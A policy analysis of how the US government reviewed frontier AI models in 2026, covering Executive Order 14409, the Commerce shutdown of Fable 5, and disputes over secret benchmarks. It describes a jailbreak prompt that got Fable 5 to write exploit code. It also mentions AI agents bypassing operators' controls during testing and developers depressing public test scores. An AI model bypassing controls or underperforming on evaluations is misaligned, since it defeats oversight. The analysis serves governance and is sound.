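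Many campaigners think voluntary testing has been tried for long enough. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organisations urged senators to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and not to weaken state laws. Two days earlier, Stan (2026) had reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws.

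*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) proposes regulating the companies that develop frontier models instead of the individual models. The rules could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year.

They first argue that training compute is a weak trigger. Developers now improve models through methods that a compute threshold captures badly, including giving a model more computing time when it answers. A threshold can also burden a small company that trains one large model for a harmless purpose. Many of the risks come from a company's general conduct, such as how well it protects its weights and how it uses models internally before release, and a reviewer who looks at one finished model will miss much of this.

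The FRONTIER Act already regulates partly by company, since it assigns its heaviest duties by revenue and spending. Regulating companies can be at least as strict as licensing models. Under Jayapal's framework, for example, Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. The framework doesn't define "AI company", and a spending threshold would also need a careful definition, because a developer could stay below it by dividing its work between subsidiaries or relying on a partner's research.

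Company rules also don't remove the need for a capability assessment, because an official can't judge whether a developer's safeguards are strong enough without knowing what its models can do. For internal use and routine updates to a closed model, Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach looks better than licensing, because the company can still correct a mistake. It is less convincing for the release of weights, which good conduct afterwards can't undo. If the invented developer were large enough to fall under such a regime, an office could inspect its procedures regularly and require approval of this model only if the developer wanted to publish its weights.

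## How the United States reviewed frontier models in 2026

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026, so the US government dealt with the year's most capable models through voluntary agreements, an executive order and export controls. It had no published, regularly revised assessment to compare those models with. Some of the main events are documented, but accounts of others rely on unnamed officials.

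| Date in 2026 | Event | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected partners only | Company announcement |
| May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the notice later disappears from its website | Press reports, with unnamed sources on who had it removed |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Published order |
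| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 widely and Mythos 5 to a few partners | Company statement |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreigners' access, and Anthropic switches off both models for everyone | Government letter, which Bloomberg published |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5, and OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to a small group | Government letter seen by reporters, company statement |
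| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | Government letter, public statements |
| 9 July | OpenAI's announced date for the full release of GPT-5.6 | Company announcement, with an unnamed source on the government's part |
| Early August | The White House finishes its review framework but doesn't publish it | Official's confirmation to reporters |
| September | Sam Altman says that OpenAI has submitted its new Astra model | Interview |

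### From Mythos to an executive order

Anthropic voluntarily restricted Mythos in April. It wanted selected partners to strengthen their defences before the technology spread, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The company said the model had already found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and the White House began drafting an order on models with such abilities.

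CAISI took down its announcement of three new testing agreements after White House officials told it to, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Transformer's sources say that CAISI continued testing.

SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that the first draft of the order asked developers for access up to 90 days before release. Trump called off a planned signing because he didn't want to slow innovation. The version he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days.

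### What the order set up

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a two-part review process.

The first part is a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA director sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order doesn't mention CAISI, but the three lead agencies must consult NIST, CAISI's parent body.

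The second part is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although several news reports describe them as a period before public release. A developer could give the government access on 1 September, partners on 1 October and the public in December, or it could release the model to partners and the public on the same day. The order has no minimum period and no procedure for approving or refusing a release.

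It also covers only hacking, so a model with ordinary hacking skills but an exceptional ability to help with dangerous biology would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the reviews were too short.

Nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevents officials from using section 3 to require a licence. Section 5 preserves any powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a licence.

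### How Fable 5 went offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

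According to Reuters, which saw the letter, Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

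That evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a prompt that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Whether this was alarming depends on whether other models could do the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models named in the report, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

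Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and had good reason to play down the Amazon finding, but the tests would be easy to repeat. If the results are right, the Amazon prompt gave an attacker nothing new. Officials could still reasonably have worried that even a harmless leak might lead to a serious one, because only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the strongest hacking model available. To judge that risk, they needed to know how far the technique could be extended, which they could not learn from a list of the vulnerabilities it had exposed.

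On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for the missing comparison. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick 12 questions, including whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against the same standard, and what would lead it to restore access.

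### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, without explaining what had changed, and reserved the right to alter the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable, although it had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if the concern was who could use the model, since Commerce could vet a short list of organisations but not Fable's millions of users.

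Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited the company's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed.

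Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says this classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. Nothing suggests that the underlying model became less capable during those 19 days, so the reversal must have been due to the safeguards, the promises or political pressure.

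### What CAISI tested and who decided

CAISI seems to have tested the models at least twice. Transformer reports that CAISI tested one of them days before the shutdown and that Chris Fall, then its head, was briefed on what the model could do. Anthropic says that CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had stopped publishing assessments by then, so the only public account of its view comes from Anthropic, the company it was testing.

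Lutnick signed the letters, but accounts conflict on how he reached his decisions. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau for export controls, testified in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). Transformer, relying partly on unnamed sources, says CAISI was peripheral and the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. It adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

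Both accounts could be partly true. CAISI may have tested the model and briefed officials who then decided on other grounds. Baran also mentions concerns from NSA reviewers, whose analysis may have counted for more. However, nobody has published a finding that explains why this model needed a licence and its competitors didn't. Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the shutdown. CAISI's findings probably had little effect on the decision to impose the controls, but they may have had more on the decision to lift them.

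### GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company began the release with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the default because it kept the best tools from users and defenders.

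OpenAI also published evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability. On the ExploitBench test, the model was competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens. It found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. A reviewer could have used these results to argue for either caution or release, and the government didn't say which results would have decided the question.

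According to Quartz (2026), two White House offices made the request, and the preview began with 20 partners. Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. On 7 July, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after CAISI did further testing, and that OpenAI's technical experts had stayed in Washington to answer questions. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

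The official was right about the order, but OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose its best product overnight. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. Developers who hear this probably won't treat the process as optional.

The framework was ready by the 1 August deadline. The benchmark and the thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House has withheld the framework from the public, even though it is unclassified, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

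In September, Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model for review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one happened. Altman's remark shows that a review took place, but not what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything in response. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, published detailed results for two Astra models on 1 December.

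CAISI kept working under its new name. In October, it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In November, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would make NSA reviews mandatory.

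### The dispute over secrecy

There is a strong case for classifying the benchmark's test tasks. Publishing them would spoil the test and could reveal unpatched vulnerabilities or what the NSA knows about breaking into networks. If the threshold were published, developers would know exactly where to stop to avoid a review. Disclosing that a particular model had crossed it would help foreign spies identify which weights were worth stealing.

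Critics mostly accept that some technical detail should stay classified. De Mooy (2026), a policy consultant, concedes this in her essay *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, but objects that officials have kept the rules secret as well as the tests. A developer can't tell which kinds of capability trigger a review, what happens if the 30 days run out, or how to challenge a decision. When she wrote in August, roughly 100 organisations had early access, with no published criteria for choosing them. Access to the best hacking model is valuable to a security company, so an official who controls the list can favour one competitor over another without anyone outside being able to prove it.

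Security can't explain all of this secrecy, because the framework isn't classified and three of the companies it applies to have seen a draft. Publishing the time limits, the possible outcomes and the name of the deciding official would not help an attacker. The British results also suggest that an office can publish what a model did without releasing the tasks it was given.

Secrecy also creates a problem for the government itself. Unnamed sources told the Hindustan Times that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had CAISI halt its public assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Without public assessments, outside researchers can't see or correct the baseline, and the next official who receives a report like Amazon's will have to rely only on the agencies' account of what other models can do.

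### Public thresholds with classified tests

De Mooy proposes a compromise borrowed from export control. For decades, the United States has published the technical limits at which its controls begin, such as the key length of an encryption product or the performance of a chip, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could tell whether they needed a licence without knowing how the government tested their products.

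The analogy between encryption products and models is weaker than it looks, because an engineer knows a product's key length from its design, but nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it has been trained and tested. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the model will face review. Only a compute threshold lets them do that reliably, and she rightly treats compute as a way to screen models, not as a definition of risk.

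A workable version would probably need three steps. First, developers would know to expect a review if their model exceeded a published compute figure. A public hacking test would then show whether the finished model was near the classified threshold, and officials would use the classified benchmark to determine whether it had crossed it. If officials ran past models on both tests and found that every model above the classified threshold scored at least 60 percent on the public one, they could publish a screening cutoff of 50 percent. A developer whose model scored 35 percent could then plan its release with some confidence, and one whose model scored 55 percent would know to ask for a review.

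The ten-point margin would be partly guesswork at first, because few models would have crossed the classified threshold. Developers could also hold down their models' scores on the public test, and officials would have to replace the test whenever it became too easy. These problems are manageable because the public score would only sort models for review. A model that scored suspiciously low for its compute could still go to the classified test.

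Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests a more formal route, in which the Commerce Department would publish technical limits for AI models under its holding category for new technologies that its control list doesn't yet cover. Every developer would face the same limits. They would be binding but apply only to exports, whereas the June order is voluntary and also covers domestic releases.

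The 12 June letter was an "is informed" letter, which officials have long used to tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence. Published thresholds will do little to limit officials' discretion if they can override them by letter at any time. The compromise would therefore need a rule that any restriction on a model below the public threshold must come with written reasons and expire quickly.

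### Missing knowledge and missing procedure

The weak comparison on 12 June was a failure of knowledge. With a current assessment, an official could have looked up which models already found vulnerabilities of this kind, then had staff try the Amazon prompt on them. That might have taken a day or two. Officials also had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria:

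- how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first. A public body should probably own such a scale, because developers benefit from low scores.

More testing would not have solved everything. Anthropic says that the US government helped to probe Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so parts of the government knew a good deal about the model. Yet *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a government that was apparently caught by surprise. If both are right, the knowledge either did not reach the people who were deciding or did not persuade them. Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that a measuring body might fail in this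 way.

The other failures in June were legal. Commerce gave no detailed reasons, published no test for getting the model back and set no deadline for its own decision. Kessler confirmed that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and said they didn't need to. The rule Lutnick relied on covers military intelligence users in certain countries, but he applied it to every foreign national. It is also unclear whether letting somebody use a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see only the model's answers, not its weights or source code, and that regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that competitors can train their own models on those answers. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

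Even a perfect capability assessment would not have fixed any of this. If the Amazon technique had exposed a truly dangerous ability, Commerce would have had good reason to act, but its authority to do so would still have been doubtful. The handling of GPT-5.6 was also mainly a procedural failure, because OpenAI had no published criteria to meet and the government had no deadline for finishing its review.

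A formal procedure wouldn't necessarily have been faster. A hearing under the July text of the FRONTIER Act could take 30 days to produce a decision, and Anthropic was back online in 19 days. But Commerce would have had to show its evidence, and Anthropic's lawyers would first have asked for the comparison with other models.
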